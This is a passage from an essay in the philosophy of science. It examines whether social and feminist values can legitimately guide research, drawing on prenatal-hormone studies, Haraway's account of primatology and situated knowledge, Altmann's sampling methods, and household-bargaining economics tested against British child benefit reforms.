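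Stewart's rule of equal scrutiny guards against favouritism but not against chance findings. A team that keeps dividing its families into smaller groups will eventually find a pattern by luck, whether or not it welcomes the result. Studying new families would be a better check than re-examining the old ones, and hormone researchers have since had several decades to study new girls.

### What later studies of CAH found

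Later researchers watched children play instead of relying on their mothers' memories. In a briefing, the British Society for Neuroendocrinology describes childhood play as the strongest evidence that early androgens influence human behaviour. Vickie Pasterski and colleagues (2005) offered toys to children aged three to ten who had CAH and to their unaffected brothers and sisters. Girls with CAH chose boys' toys more than their sisters did, while boys with CAH did not differ from their brothers.

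Pasterski's team also tested a social explanation, that parents treat a daughter with CAH more like a son. They found instead that parents praised daughters with CAH more than their other daughters for playing with girls' toys. The assumption that upbringing did not produce the difference had been a guess in 1972, but now there was evidence for it, at least for this kind of encouragement.

Psychologists usually report the size of such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

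*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means that about 79 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, so the two groups overlap a lot even when the effect is large.

Summarising the research in *Evidence and Implications From a Natural Experiment of Prenatal Androgen Effects*, the psychologists Sheri Berenbaum and Adriene Beltz report large effects on interest in gendered activities, moderate effects on spatial ability, and small or no effects on gender identity. The result for identity agrees with an older count by Arianne Dessens and colleagues (2005), who gathered published reports on 250 people with CAH and two X chromosomes raised as girls and found that 13, about 5 per cent, had serious problems with their gender identity.

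The spatial result is less certain. In 2008 David Puts and colleagues combined the existing studies and found that girls and women with CAH outperformed others on spatial tasks, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.47. Marcia Collaer and Melissa Hines combined the studies again in 2020 and found no evidence of an advantage.

Rebecca Jordan-Young made the most thorough case against the whole programme in *Brain Storm* (2010), for which she examined more than 300 studies. Researchers cannot randomly assign babies to have CAH, so she judged the research by the standards for studies without random assignment, which include agreement among many imperfect studies. Mary Stewart Van Leeuwen, reviewing the book, compares the case against tobacco, which would have failed if a significant share of studies had found that smoking a pack a day did no harm. Jordan-Young concluded that both the theory and its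 methods need drastic overhaul. She also stressed that girls with CAH differ from their sisters in more than hormones. They may grow up with frequent medical examinations, genital surgery, the effects of illness, and parents who have been told to expect masculine behaviour.

These objections are stronger against some findings than others. Disagreement among studies is a serious problem for the findings on spatial ability, but much less so for those on toy choice. Illness alone probably does not explain the girls' toy choices, because boys with CAH have the same disease and play like other boys. But those boys have not had their genitals examined for signs of the wrong sex, so the comparison does not rule out the possibility that medical attention affected how the girls play.

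A 2016 experiment by Hines and colleagues bears most directly on Longino's two models. They told children that particular objects were for girls or for boys, and had them watch men and women choose between objects. Girls with CAH responded less than other girls to being told that an object was for girls, and copied the women's choices less. Hines and colleagues concluded that androgens may affect play by changing how a girl responds to what she learns about gender, and not only by permanently altering her brain before birth.

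The linear-hormonal model's link between early androgens and play has survived better measurement, and a version of Edelman's model that left it out would now be hard to defend. But the linear model's direct path from prenatal hormones to behaviour looks too simple, because a child's dealings with other people seem to be part of the route. That is closer to what Longino and Doell hoped for, although Hines's experiment did not test whether experience selects among groups of nerve cells and provided no evidence about conscious intention. Researchers who had followed Haack's advice and waited would have lost nothing, provided that somebody was still studying both possibilities.

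### Public trust

Even if Anderson is right that values can guide research without corrupting it, scientists may still need to keep them out so that other people can believe the results. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright (2018) found this argument in the work of W. E. B. Du Bois, the sociologist and campaigner for Black Americans' rights. Du Bois wanted research to serve social reform, but he thought that scientists should aim only at truth while doing the research. A democracy needs reliable information to make good policy. If citizens suspect that scientists shape their findings to promote a cause, they will stop listening, and the research will help neither knowledge nor reform.

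Unusually, Bright defends the value-free ideal on political grounds. This is consistent with the ideal, which restricts how scientists judge evidence, not a society's reasons for wanting them to follow it.

The argument depends on how citizens react, which is an empirical question. Kevin Elliott and three colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments about an imaginary scientist who studies bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Some participants read that the scientist valued public health or economic growth, and others read nothing about values. Disclosure tended to lower the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether the participant shared the values and whether the conclusion went against those values. Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato (2022) repeated the study with a larger sample and did not find that disclosure as such reduced trust, but participants trusted a scientist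 who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first.

Hicks and Lobato's result suggests that citizens object to particular values more than to values in general, which counts against Bright's argument but does not refute it. People who read one paragraph about an invented chemist may react differently to a feminist who publishes on sex differences, and Du Bois was worried about the long-term reputation of science. But secrecy would be a poor remedy, because a scientist's values could do more damage if the public discovered them later than if the scientist admitted them.

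### The new demarcation problem

Critics who reject the value-free ideal still want to condemn a tobacco company that designs its studies to find no harm. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt (2022) call the task of separating legitimate from illegitimate influences of values the new demarcation problem, after the older problem of separating science from pseudoscience. They sort the existing answers by what makes an influence legitimate. It may be legitimate because the values are good, because they play only a permitted role, or because their effects on research are beneficial. Other philosophers look to whether researchers keep to conventions their colleagues rely on, or whether the scientific community as a whole is well organised.

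These answers differ on whether Longino and Doell's choice was legitimate. If good values are enough, it was legitimate provided that feminism is right. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands but not to count as a reason for believing a hypothesis, so on her account the choice was illegitimate if it amounted to accepting Edelman's model. Longino would ask whether other researchers could criticise the choice and whether she and Doell had to respond. In her later work, researchers don't have to abandon an assumption merely because its support is weak, but they must admit the weakness and give up any excessive confidence in the assumption.

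One of Holman and Wilholt's requirements for a good answer is that science remain useful to people with different values. This requirement is hard to meet if the reason for preferring a model is political. Longino and Doell's politics give someone who does not share them no reason to prefer Edelman's model, and a researcher who believes that women belong at home could use the same gap in the evidence to choose the linear-hormonal model.

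## Haraway on primate research and situated knowledge

Longino and Doell compared theories that others had already developed. Haraway was more interested in an earlier stage of research, when an observer decides what to look at and what to write down. Her *Primate Visions* (1989), a history of primatology (the study of monkeys, apes and their relatives), covers museums, laboratories and television films as well as fieldwork. Fieldwork is a good test of her views because nobody watching forty baboons can record everything they do.

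### The baboons nobody followed

Savanna baboons live in troops with many adults of both sexes, and they were the first monkeys that researchers studied at length in the wild. Sherwood Washburn, co-author of the best-known version of man-the-hunter, studied them around 1960 with Irven DeVore, and they described a troop organised around an alliance of high-ranking males. According to the primatologist Sarah Hrdy's *Raising Darwin's Consciousness* (1990), the prevailing picture for the next two decades was that males competed for rank, the winners got the females, and mothers were too absorbed in their infants to affect the rest of the troop. Hrdy remarks that this picture closely resembled the American universities and companies of the time.

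Observers also had ordinary reasons for watching males. A troop had fewer males than females, and the males were bigger, noisier and easier to tell apart. Darwin's theory of sexual selection led people to expect that the important contest was between males, for mates. Hrdy cites a 1979 textbook which reported that a fifth of male rhesus monkeys did four-fifths of the breeding, while nearly all the fertile females became pregnant. Its author concluded that only males were directly involved in selection. That doesn't follow, because a female whose infants all die leaves no more descendants than one who never conceives.

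Researchers revised this account once they could recognise individual females and followed them over time. They found that males are the temporary members, moving to a new troop every four or five years, while females stay where they were born. Females have their own rank order, which can last for generations, and a daughter's rank depends largely on her mother's.

Barbara Smuts watched females through pregnancy and nursing as well as when they were in heat, and found that each stayed near one or two of the troop's eighteen or so males throughout. These males seldom handled her infant, but their presence may have protected it from attack. Earlier observers had missed these relationships too. They had usually recorded a female's interactions with males only when she was in heat, so they had little chance of seeing a relationship that wasn't about sex.

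Hrdy began her own fieldwork in 1971, studying langur monkeys at Mount Abu in India. Males who entered a troop there sometimes killed the infants, and the mothers often mated with the killer soon afterwards. The philosopher Robert Wilson (2002), in *I, Primate*, recounts that Hrdy rejected the idea that the killing was pathological. She argued that natural selection had favoured both the males' behaviour and the mothers' response.

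Haraway devoted chapters of *Primate Visions* to Hrdy, Jeanne Altmann, Linda Fedigan and Adrienne Zihlman, but she treated their work as resting on assumptions too. Hrdy relied on sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by its effects on how many descendants an animal leaves. Haraway later wrote that in such accounts the female becomes "the calculating, maximizing machine that males had long been".

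### Altmann's rules for watching

Jeanne Altmann, who studied baboons at Amboseli in Kenya, made the most important change in method. In *Observational Study of Behavior*, Altmann (1974) calls the usual practice ad libitum sampling, in which the observer writes down as much as possible of whatever is easiest to see. If such notes contain more fights by males than by females, they cannot show whether males fight more or their fights are just more conspicuous. Altmann reports that she and her husband had found a midday peak in baboons' social behaviour, and suspected that it arose from their own tendency to take a break when nothing interesting was happening.

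Some researchers had tried to correct casual notes by measuring how often each animal was in view. If an animal appeared in *n* out of *N* spot checks, and the observer recorded *x* of its fights, they took the true number of fights to be proportional to

*x* × *N* / *n*.

Suppose an observer saw a male in 80 of 100 checks and recorded 40 fights for him, and saw a female in 40 of 100 checks and recorded 10 fights for her. The correction gives 50 fights for him and 25 for her, so he seems to fight twice as often as she does. But Altmann pointed out that a long chase can bring both animals into the open, even if one of them is rarely visible. If the observer saw every fight, the male fought four times as often, as the original figures showed, and the correction made the estimate worse.

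Altmann's alternative was focal-animal sampling. The observer chooses one animal, for example from a random list or a fixed rota, and follows it for a set period. The observer records every instance of the behaviours under study, the length of the period, and how much of it the animal spent in view. A quiet female then gets as much observation time as a male who spends the morning chasing rivals, and the observer can compare how often per hour each performs a behaviour.

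Altmann showed that casual watching could exaggerate male aggression, but she did not measure how much it had done so in earlier baboon studies. In a 1991 study of conflict among rhesus monkeys, Irwin Bernstein found that casual notes tended to miss brief responses and understated the part played by younger animals. This confirms that casual observation can bias results, though the bias he found concerned age, not sex.

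Altmann's argument does not depend on feminism, and her rules apply equally to gulls, sticklebacks and schoolchildren. She describes the purpose of research design as reducing the number of plausible hypotheses that fit the data, so her rules are a way of reducing underdetermination.

But they leave an earlier choice open. Altmann lists five things that someone might mean by asking whether males are more aggressive than females, including whether males spend more of the day in aggressive behaviour, whether they start more fights, and whether their attacks are more dangerous. Each question needs different data, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what is important, which she left outside the scope of her paper. Even under the value-free ideal, a value could legitimately guide that choice, as long as nobody reports the answer to one question as the answer to another.

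### The argument of "Situated Knowledges"

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) set out the theory of objectivity behind this history. The essay grew out of her commentary on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding. It is dense and full of metaphor, but its argument can be stated fairly plainly.

Haraway begins with a view that had tempted her, that science is nothing but rhetoric and scientists establish a fact simply by winning a struggle to persuade people. This view had seemed a powerful way to challenge scientific claims hostile to women, but she came to think that it weakened feminists too, because if physics and car repair are only texts, feminists have no reason to learn either. She wanted to admit that all knowledge has a history and still keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

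She also rejects the opposite view, that a scientist can stand outside every position and report what is there. She calls this the god trick of "seeing everything from nowhere". Her example is a book for the centenary of the National Geographic Society, which ends with colour pictures of the outer planets and of cells fighting viruses. Technicians had assembled the planets from digital signals and enhanced the colours, and the cells could be seen only with tools such as lasers and electron microscopes, yet the pictures look like snapshots. Haraway doesn't deny that Jupiter is real, but she wants people to know how the picture was made, because an instrument that detects some things will miss others.

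Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. *All seeing depends on a body or an instrument that registers some things and misses others.* Haraway argues for this with examples. A dog sees little colour but has a large part of its brain devoted to smell, and an insect's compound eyes give it a different picture from ours.
2. *Other kinds of knowledge resemble seeing in this respect.* She mostly asserts this, and openly describes her use of vision as a metaphor.
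3. *If people conceal the position from which they make a claim, others cannot hold them to account for what it leaves out.* She argues for this briefly, and calls such claims irresponsible in the literal sense that nobody can be made to answer for them.
4. *A claim is objective only if someone can be held to account for it.* She asserts this, and it is close to a new definition of objectivity.
5. *Therefore only a partial view, from a position that others can identify, can be objective.* In her words, "only partial perspective promises objective vision".

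Haraway's argument depends mostly on accountability, which a critic could reject as a requirement for objectivity. An anonymous caller who reports a fire may be right even though nobody can question them. Haraway's best reply is that objectivity concerns whether other people have good reason to rely on a claim, rather than whether it is true, so the fire brigade would still have to check the caller's report.

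Haraway's conclusion also makes a partial perspective necessary for objectivity, but not sufficient. She says that "not just any partial perspective will do". For example, an observer could admit to having watched only male primates, from a parked car, and still miscount their fights.

She applies the same reasoning to relativism, which she takes to be the view that all positions are equally good. She calls it another version of the god trick, though it looks like the opposite, and describes it as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Someone who declares every position equal has not examined any of them and does not have to defend their own.

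Haraway adds that people in subordinate positions are more likely to see through the god trick, because they have had practice at noticing when powerful people leave things out or present their own view as everybody's. She gives little evidence for this and relies largely on other feminist writers, but she qualifies the claim heavily. Subordinate positions are not "innocent", she warns, and others should question them as critically as any other position. Privileged people may also romanticise them. Nor does simply being a woman or a colonised person produce knowledge, because people have to learn to see from below.

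Her last claim is that researchers should picture what they study as an agent rather than as raw material. In the social sciences she has a good argument, since people under study answer back and change what a researcher can find out. She then asserts that the same must be true of the other sciences, but it is hard to see what this would mean for an electron. Her image is Coyote, the trickster of Native American stories from the Southwest, whom people keep trying to understand while knowing that he will fool them. If she means only that the world can upset our expectations, the claim is true but modest, and the baboons are a good example. Haraway ends this part of the essay with primatology, where she thought biologists by then described females as having almost no passive properties.

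Altmann's rules show what accountability can mean in practice. An observer using them records which animal she followed, for how long, and for how much of that time it was out of sight. Casual notes presented as a description of "the troop" omit all of this, which makes them a minor example of what Haraway calls the god trick. A defender of the value-free ideal can also cite Altmann's rules, because a rota stops the observer's preferences from deciding which animal to watch. The two readings are compatible, because the rota removes one influence and the record of time in view makes some of the remaining limits public.

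### Haraway, Harding and Longino

Haraway's claim about subordinate positions comes from standpoint theory, which Nancy Hartsock, Harding and other feminists developed from the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism better than owners do. The theory holds that socially subordinate positions can offer an advantage in knowing some things. For example, a live-in maid has to learn how her employers' household works, while they can remain ignorant of hers. In most versions, the maid's position gives her only an opportunity, and she would have to reflect on that position, probably with others, to understand why households are arranged this way.

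Harding drew from this an ideal she called strong objectivity. She asked researchers to start from the lives of people at the margins, and to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine the evidence. *Objectivity Rehabilitated* (Axtell, 2016) explains that supporters call ordinary detachment "weak" because it excuses the scientific community from criticism. For example, a biologist may follow all the rules for handling data without ever asking why everyone in the department studies males.

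Haraway shares that aim but doubts that there is a single feminist standpoint. People differ in race, class and nation as well as gender, and nobody can occupy every subordinate position at once. She therefore hopes to connect many partial views rather than look for the best one.

Longino doesn't give any position special authority. She wants the subjective to become objective by making sure that accepted claims have survived criticism from several points of view, "not by canonizing one subjectivity over others", as Axtell quotes her. On her account, women in primatology were valuable because they were likely to raise objections that men had missed, and men could still object to what the women said.

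A team of men might publish a study of rank among male baboons and openly explain why they chose males. Harding would probably criticise their starting point. Haraway could accept the study as long as the team did not present it as an account of baboon society in general. Longino would ask whether other primatologists could challenge the study in public, and whether the field changed its views when they had a good case.

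Haraway and Longino are closer than this suggests. Haraway writes that situated knowledge is about communities, not isolated individuals, and describes rational knowledge as a process of ongoing critical interpretation. But she gives no rules for running such a community, whereas Longino specifies who must be able to criticise and who must respond. Longino also gives data a clearer role, treating them as the grounds for judging a theory that are hardest to overturn. Haraway pays more attention to instruments and ways of recording. These matter because a community open to everyone's criticism can still have blind spots caused by its equipment or notebooks. For example, women who took casual notes would probably also have recorded too many conspicuous fights.

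### If every view is partial, what is wrong with bias?

In "Quine as Feminist" (1993), the philosopher Louise Antony described a difficulty for feminist theories of knowledge that is now known as the bias paradox. Feminists criticise research for being biased towards men, but many also argue that nobody can be impartial and that impartiality is a bad ideal. If all research is partial, calling the early baboon studies partial is no criticism of them.

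Haraway answers that the fault lies in hiding partiality, not in being partial. People did this when they described male baboons and called it baboon society. This answer deals with some cases, but a researcher could avoid the fault by being frank. A primatologist might announce that he watches males because he believes females have no influence on the troop. He would have stated his position and invited questions, but his belief about females would still be wrong.

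Antony's own solution was to count a bias as bad if it leads people away from the truth, and to use empirical research to find out which biases do that and which help people reach it. Nobody could learn anything without some tendency to notice certain things and ignore others.

The baboon studies fit her solution well. Researchers had said that male alliances gave the troop its structure. Others then followed the females and found that the males kept leaving, while the female rank order lasted for generations. The earlier account was wrong about a subject it claimed to cover, and we can say so without supposing that anyone watched from nowhere. But this solution relies on accuracy, an epistemic value. Haraway does ask for faithful accounts, but "Situated Knowledges" discusses accountability much more than how to tell whether an account is faithful. Longino's theory handles the paradox better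 because she kept agreement with observation as a standard.

The anthropologist Matt Cartmill satirized the same difficulty in *Primate visions* (1991), a review that shares the book's title. He accused Haraway of selecting and distorting historical evidence, and added that she could not regard this as a criticism because she thought all interpretations were biased. Improbable Research's *An epic unfavorable book review* (2011) reprints the opening, where he says the book "clatters around in a dark closet of irrelevancies for 450 pages". The joke works as an argument only if Haraway thinks all biased accounts are equally good, which "Situated Knowledges" denies. Whether she selected and distorted evidence is a separate question that only a comparison with the historical sources could settle.

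### Primatologists and the charge of relativism

Others shared Cartmill's hostility. Fedigan, a primatologist and one of Haraway's subjects, suggested several reasons for it. Primatologists felt that Haraway was challenging their authority, and some who had lived through the events did not recognise her version of them. Many also found her prose impossible to read. The primatologist Alison Jolly called it "armor-plated, post-modern, feminist jargon".

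Some critics made the more serious charge that Haraway left feminists with no basis for their arguments. *Feminism, Primatology, and Ethical Naturalism* (2016) accuses her of "nihilistic relativism", which it calls disastrous for feminism. On this view, feminists can condemn patriarchal customs for conflicting with women's natural needs, but they lose that argument if there are no facts about nature to appeal to.

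Haraway had denied in print that she was a relativist, and *Primate Visions* itself describes science as storytelling under constraints, in which "not just anything can emerge as fact." ProSocial World's *From Objective Science to Situated Perspectives* (2026), a sympathetic essay from within primatology, argues that her critics misread a study of how primatologists produce knowledge as a denial that they have any. That seems right about her intentions. But readers had some reason for alarm, because she also wrote that facts are "types of stories", that objects do not exist in advance of the boundaries people draw, and that her approach was not a version of realism.

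Hrdy, whose own work was part of Haraway's evidence, agreed that male bias had misled primatology for over twenty years. But she worried that feminist scholars, by finding bias everywhere, were encouraging people to ask whether we can know anything at all, and she cited Haraway as an example. She also rejected "conscious partiality", which she described as the idea that since everyone is biased, researchers should choose the ideologically correct bias. She saw no advantage in deciding beforehand what research may find. Her objection resembles Anderson's test of whether values have driven research to a predetermined conclusion.

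Hrdy's objection to conscious partiality doesn't apply well to Haraway, who refused to treat subordinate views as beyond criticism. Hrdy's remedy was to invite many inquiries, repeat old studies and encourage challenges to current theories, which she thought scientists already did. Although she rejected feminist programmes for science, her remedy is close to what the feminist philosopher Longino recommends in her account of objectivity.

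Some readers outside the field were friendlier. Kirkus Reviews praised *Primate Visions* as extraordinary and quoted Haraway's warning that it would not be "a disinterested, objective study". At a 1996 symposium in Brazil, primatologists met scholars who study science. In *A well-articulated primatology*, the sociologist Bruno Latour recalls that the symposium first presented the two groups as opposing camps, which he thought bizarre. Wilson, reviewing the book that came out of the meeting, called Haraway's chapter one of its treasures but found that the primatologists' chapters hardly mentioned her work.

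Attitudes seem to have softened since. Georgic (2026), in *The Reflexive Primatologist*, describes the 2025 congress of the International Primatological Society in Madagascar, where people talked freely about the limits of objectivity and about how researchers' backgrounds affect their work. Georgic's main example is a session to choose the 25 most endangered primates. A speaker wanted to list the black-and-white ruffed lemur for the political effect of listing it, although many other lemurs are rarer. None of the primatologists Georgic spoke to thought the process was objective science.

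The example supports Haraway less than it might appear to. The list is a way to attract attention and money, so it concerns how people use results, where the value-free ideal allows values. The example would support her more if the hope of publicity had affected anyone's estimate of how many lemurs were left.

### Women, feminism or better methods?

Haraway's history suggests that primatology improved as women entered it. The Persistent's *Even Jane Goodall Had a Sexist Boss* reports that women now make up at least half of the field, and that Goodall and other well-known women inspired many of them. But other changes happened as women arrived, and Fedigan tried to separate them in a 1997 chapter, "Is Primatology a Feminist Science?". She checked primatology for the features feminist writers wanted in a feminist science, such as attention to females' point of view and to researchers' own assumptions.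 Primatology had many of them, but most primatologists did not call themselves feminists.

The match doesn't show that feminism produced the change. Altmann's sampling rules gave observers of either sex a reason to watch inconspicuous animals. Sociobiology gave them another, because it treats each female as an individual whose choices affect how many of her young survive. Wilson notes that Hrdy credits sociobiology with a liberating view of mothers. Many feminists distrusted it as sexism in scientific form. *Is sociobiology amendable* recounts that feminist biologists who used Darwinian theory faced rejection from both feminists and sociobiologists.

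Feminism could still have caused or motivated the new research. Hrdy writes of starting to look at the world "from a female point of view", and people who expected females to matter were more likely to spend years following them. But there was a good reason to watch females for longer whatever one thinks about women, because someone who watches a female only when she is in heat cannot discover whether her friendship with a male lasts through pregnancy. Smuts could also have found that females had no regular companions when they were pregnant or nursing.

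Research in Japan offers a rough comparison. Japanese primatologists of the 1950s, most of them men, named individual monkeys and tracked their families for years. In 1958 Syunzo Kawamura reported that daughters in a troop of macaques took their ranks from their mothers, long before most American and European researchers paid much attention to female rank. That discovery therefore required recognising individual females and knowing their relatives, but not feminism or a large number of women researchers. The comparison is less helpful for friendships between males and females or for females' choice of mates, because in the research on baboons and langurs, an interest in females' lives, better sampling and a new evolutionary theory all arrived within about a decade, often in the work of the same person.

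## Household economics and whether simplicity is a neutral standard

Better methods explain much of what changed in primatology, and defenders of the value-free ideal can generalize from such cases. When the data are compatible with several theories, scientists can still prefer the one that is simpler or that agrees better with the rest of science. If epistemic values like these always settled the choice, scientists would not need social values to make it. Longino answered this argument in two essays, published in 1995 and 1996, and one of her main examples is how economists model the family.

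### Two lists of virtues

Thomas Kuhn published a list of epistemic values in 1977. Longino compared it with a second list she compiled from the writings of feminist scientists and philosophers.

| Kuhn's list | Longino's list |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the theory agrees with observations | Empirical adequacy: the same |
| Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories | Novelty: it departs from accepted theories, or explains something they neglected |
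| Simplicity: it needs few kinds of basic thing or process | Ontological heterogeneity: it gives different kinds of thing equal standing, instead of treating one as the norm |
| Breadth of scope: it explains more than it was designed to explain | Mutuality of interaction: causes affect one another, and none is in control |
| Fruitfulness: it leads to new findings and new problems | Applicability to human needs: it can help to reduce hunger or illness |
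| | Diffusion of power: people can use it without rare expertise or costly equipment |

Kuhn did not think his list was complete or that scientists could apply it mechanically. Vacura reports that Kuhn called the items values because they influence a choice without determining it. They also conflict, since a theory that explains a wider range of phenomena often fits each of them less closely.

Longino called the list feminist because, if differences in power between men and women shape some subject, research guided by these standards is more likely to reveal them. She did not claim that women naturally prefer theories of the second kind, and she saw no evidence that they do. She offered the list as a contrast that would show whether Kuhn's values are as neutral as they look, and stopped short of arguing that feminists should adopt it.

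Consistency with accepted theories is a good guide to truth only if those theories are true. If they overlook women, a scientist who insists on consistency with them will overlook women too. As one example, Longino cites Haraway's complaint that Hrdy relied on sociobiology.

The last two items on Longino's list challenge the value-free ideal less than the others do. Longino herself says they bear more on which theories to work on than on which are plausible, and the ideal has always allowed values to guide the choice of what to work on. Her case therefore depends mostly on consistency and simplicity. In *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* (Longino, 1995), she claims that in certain contexts the only reasons for preferring a virtue from either list are social and political.

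### One decision-maker or several

Surveys usually record what a household buys, not who in the household wanted it. Economists long modelled each household as one person with one budget and one set of preferences. Paul Samuelson justified this in 1956 by assuming that the members of a family reach a consensus. Gary Becker later assumed that a family has a head who cares about the others and controls enough of the money to bring their behaviour into line with his wishes.

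Longino objects that such a model treats everyone's interests as the same as those of the head of the household. If a woman goes without a winter coat so that her husband can smoke, an economist using the model will see only a household that prefers tobacco to coats. This objection fits Becker's version better than Samuelson's, in which people who want different things can still agree on how to rank their options. Longino adds that the model indirectly encourages welfare officials to assume that families ought to work this way.

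A model with two decision-makers is more complicated, but a basic version needs only one extra quantity. Suppose that a wife would spend a share *a* of the household's money on children's clothes if she alone decided, and that her husband would spend a share *b*. Let *m*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that her wishes carry. If the couple compromise in proportion to their influence, the share they actually spend is

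*s* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

If *a* is 12 per cent, *b* is 4 per cent and the couple spend £200 a week, then when *m* is 0.4 they spend 7.2 per cent, or £14.40, on children's clothes. If *m* rises to 0.6 because the wife now receives some of the income that used to go to her husband, they spend 8.8 per cent, or £17.60. In the one-decision-maker model, only the couple's total income matters, so spending on children's clothes doesn't depend on which spouse receives it. Economists call this prediction income pooling.

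Longino considers the case where the two models fit the data equally well. An economist could then use simplicity to reject the second model only if simple theories are more likely to be true. Someone might believe they are because the world itself is simple, but that claim needs grounds. Without any, Longino writes, "metaphysics and method are operating in the service of politics".

However, the one-decision-maker model is not obviously the simpler one. It has fewer decision-makers in each home but requires two kinds overall, because people act as individuals until they marry and as part of a household afterwards. A bargaining model requires only individuals. Longino concedes in a note that a theory with fewer kinds of entity may need more kinds of process. An economist who appeals to simplicity therefore has to say what should be counted, and Longino could argue that social values may influence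 that decision too.

### Who receives the money

Economists could use evidence, rather than simplicity, to choose between the models, because the models make different predictions about whether families pool their income. Pooling is hard to test, since a wife who earns more may also differ from other wives in many other ways. Researchers needed a case in which something outside the family changed which spouse was paid.

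Britain used to support parents partly through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. In the late 1970s it phased out the allowance, and by 1979 it had replaced it with child benefit, a tax-free payment to the mother. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) compared families' spending before and after the change. They focused on clothing because it is usually clear who will wear it, and found that spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's.

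In *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, Fisher (2015) puts the money that changed hands at about 6 per cent of an average household's spending. Fisher also summarises a second study of the reform, by Jennifer Ward-Batts (2008), whose estimates imply that spending on women's clothes rose by about 22 per cent and spending on men's fell by about 43 per cent. Families also spent a larger share of their income on toys and pocket money, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

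These results seem to refute income pooling, but fashions, prices and women's wages were changing in the same years. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Hotchkiss (2005) therefore looked at couples without children, whom the reform did not affect. Their relative spending on women's clothes rose too. Hotchkiss concluded that the evidence could rule out neither pooling nor bargaining. Ward-Batts, using records of individual households, found no similar shifts among childless couples, so the disagreement is partly about how to analyse the same period.

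Fisher studied a later British reform, which in 2003 split a tax credit for low-paid families in two and paid the part for children to their main carer. In couples, 87 per cent of these payments went to the woman. Fisher compared 1,252 low-income couples with 2,505 middle-income couples, whom the reform affected much less, and found no clear effect on spending on clothing. Fisher suggests that couples had less reason to disagree about clothes, which had become much cheaper by then.

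Other spending did seem to change. Families spent about a third less on gambling and more on toys and musical instruments. Spending on home improvements rose steeply, from only £1.31 a week. The size of that rise is doubtful because Fisher reports it as 108.6 per cent in the text, but the coefficient in the results works out at about 1,086 per cent. Fisher also tested many kinds of spending, which makes it more likely that some effects arose by chance.

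In recent experiments, researchers have chosen at random whether to pay the mother or the father. GlobalDev, a research blog, summarises trials in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco and North Macedonia, most of which found no difference in spending on children. The exception was North Macedonia, where payments to women raised spending on food, according to J-PAL's *Empowering Women through Targeted Conditional Cash Transfers*. *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers*, which reports an experiment in India, found little change in what households bought, although the women who were paid gained influence over decisions.

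Both models can accommodate findings of no difference, even though such findings look like support for the one-decision-maker model. In the formula above, *s* stays the same if husband and wife have the same tastes, or if the payment is too small to change *m*. Doepke and Tertilt (2019) argue that the effect of paying women depends on why they spend more on children. According to Fisher (2014), an earlier version of the tax-credit study, one of their models predicts that couples in a more equal society will behave as if they pooled their income, even though each partner decides separately.

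Perhaps the most direct evidence against treating a household as a single decision-maker is an experiment by Ingvild Almås and colleagues, cited by Lindahl, Rosenqvist and Selin (2023) in *Gender-targeted transfers by default?*. Poor married mothers accepted a smaller payment to the family in exchange for controlling it themselves. They would have had no reason to do this if they thought it made no difference which spouse was paid. Strict income pooling is therefore probably false for at least some families, but the common belief that mothers will always spend more of a payment on their children is not much better supported.

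### Accuracy or heterogeneity?

Economists tested both models against what people bought and chose, so they found the evidence against the one-decision-maker model by applying accuracy, a standard on both lists. Longino asked how to choose between the models if they fitted the evidence equally well. Once economists thought to check who was paid, they no longer had to assume that the models fitted equally well. Simplicity even helped, because the simpler model made a definite prediction that could fail, whereas the model with two decision-makers is compatible with spending that shifts or stays the same.

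Heterogeneity helped at an earlier stage, by guiding the choice of data. An economist who treats a couple as one person has little reason to ask which of them receives a payment. People who expected husbands and wives to differ did have a reason, so they looked at data that others had not thought important. Chau thinks values should work this way, guiding a research strategy but not the acceptance of its results. This use of heterogeneity also passes Anderson's test, because the randomised trials could disappoint people who expected mothers to spend more on children, and most of them did.

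But feminism was not the only source of this expectation. Economists such as Marilyn Manser, Murray Brown, Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney had published bargaining models of marriage around 1980, using standard game theory. Longino accepts that non-feminists also value some of the virtues on her list. The case shows that heterogeneity can be useful in research, but not that anyone needs a political reason to value it.

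Her argument has more force where an assumption is hard to check. Families spend much of their money on food, heating and rent, and a survey cannot record who benefits. Researchers who measure living standards therefore often assume that everyone in a household has an equal share. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, notes that if parents spend child benefit entirely on their children, a method that assumes equal sharing will underestimate how much the children gain.

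The working paper drops the assumption of equal sharing and infers each adult's share of total spending from the clothes bought for them. This is more realistic, but it requires a further assumption about how clothing relates to other spending, because a man who has few clothes because he dislikes shopping may still get the larger share of the food. Equal sharing is simpler and needs less data, which may be the only reasons it is still used. It still makes poor women in comfortable households invisible in the statistics, whether or not anyone intended that.

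### Two ways to read the argument

Longino concludes that epistemic and contextual values cannot be cleanly separated. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson finds two different arguments for this in Longino's essays and later extends both to machine learning.

On the first reading, values justify the choice of standards. Someone who prefers consistency to novelty needs a reason. If they answer that consistency is an epistemic value, they assume that epistemic values are the right ones to use, which is what they needed to show. Johnson compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, that we cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that it always has. The justification has to end somewhere, and Johnson suspects that it has to end with a social value.

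That suspicion is the argument's weak point. Johnson admits in a note that the argument would be conclusive only if someone showed that non-epistemic values alone can end the regress, and only sketches how to show this. A scientist might instead end the regress by appealing to the aim of finding out what is true. Choosing that aim may itself express a value, but defenders of the value-free ideal accepted that value from the start.

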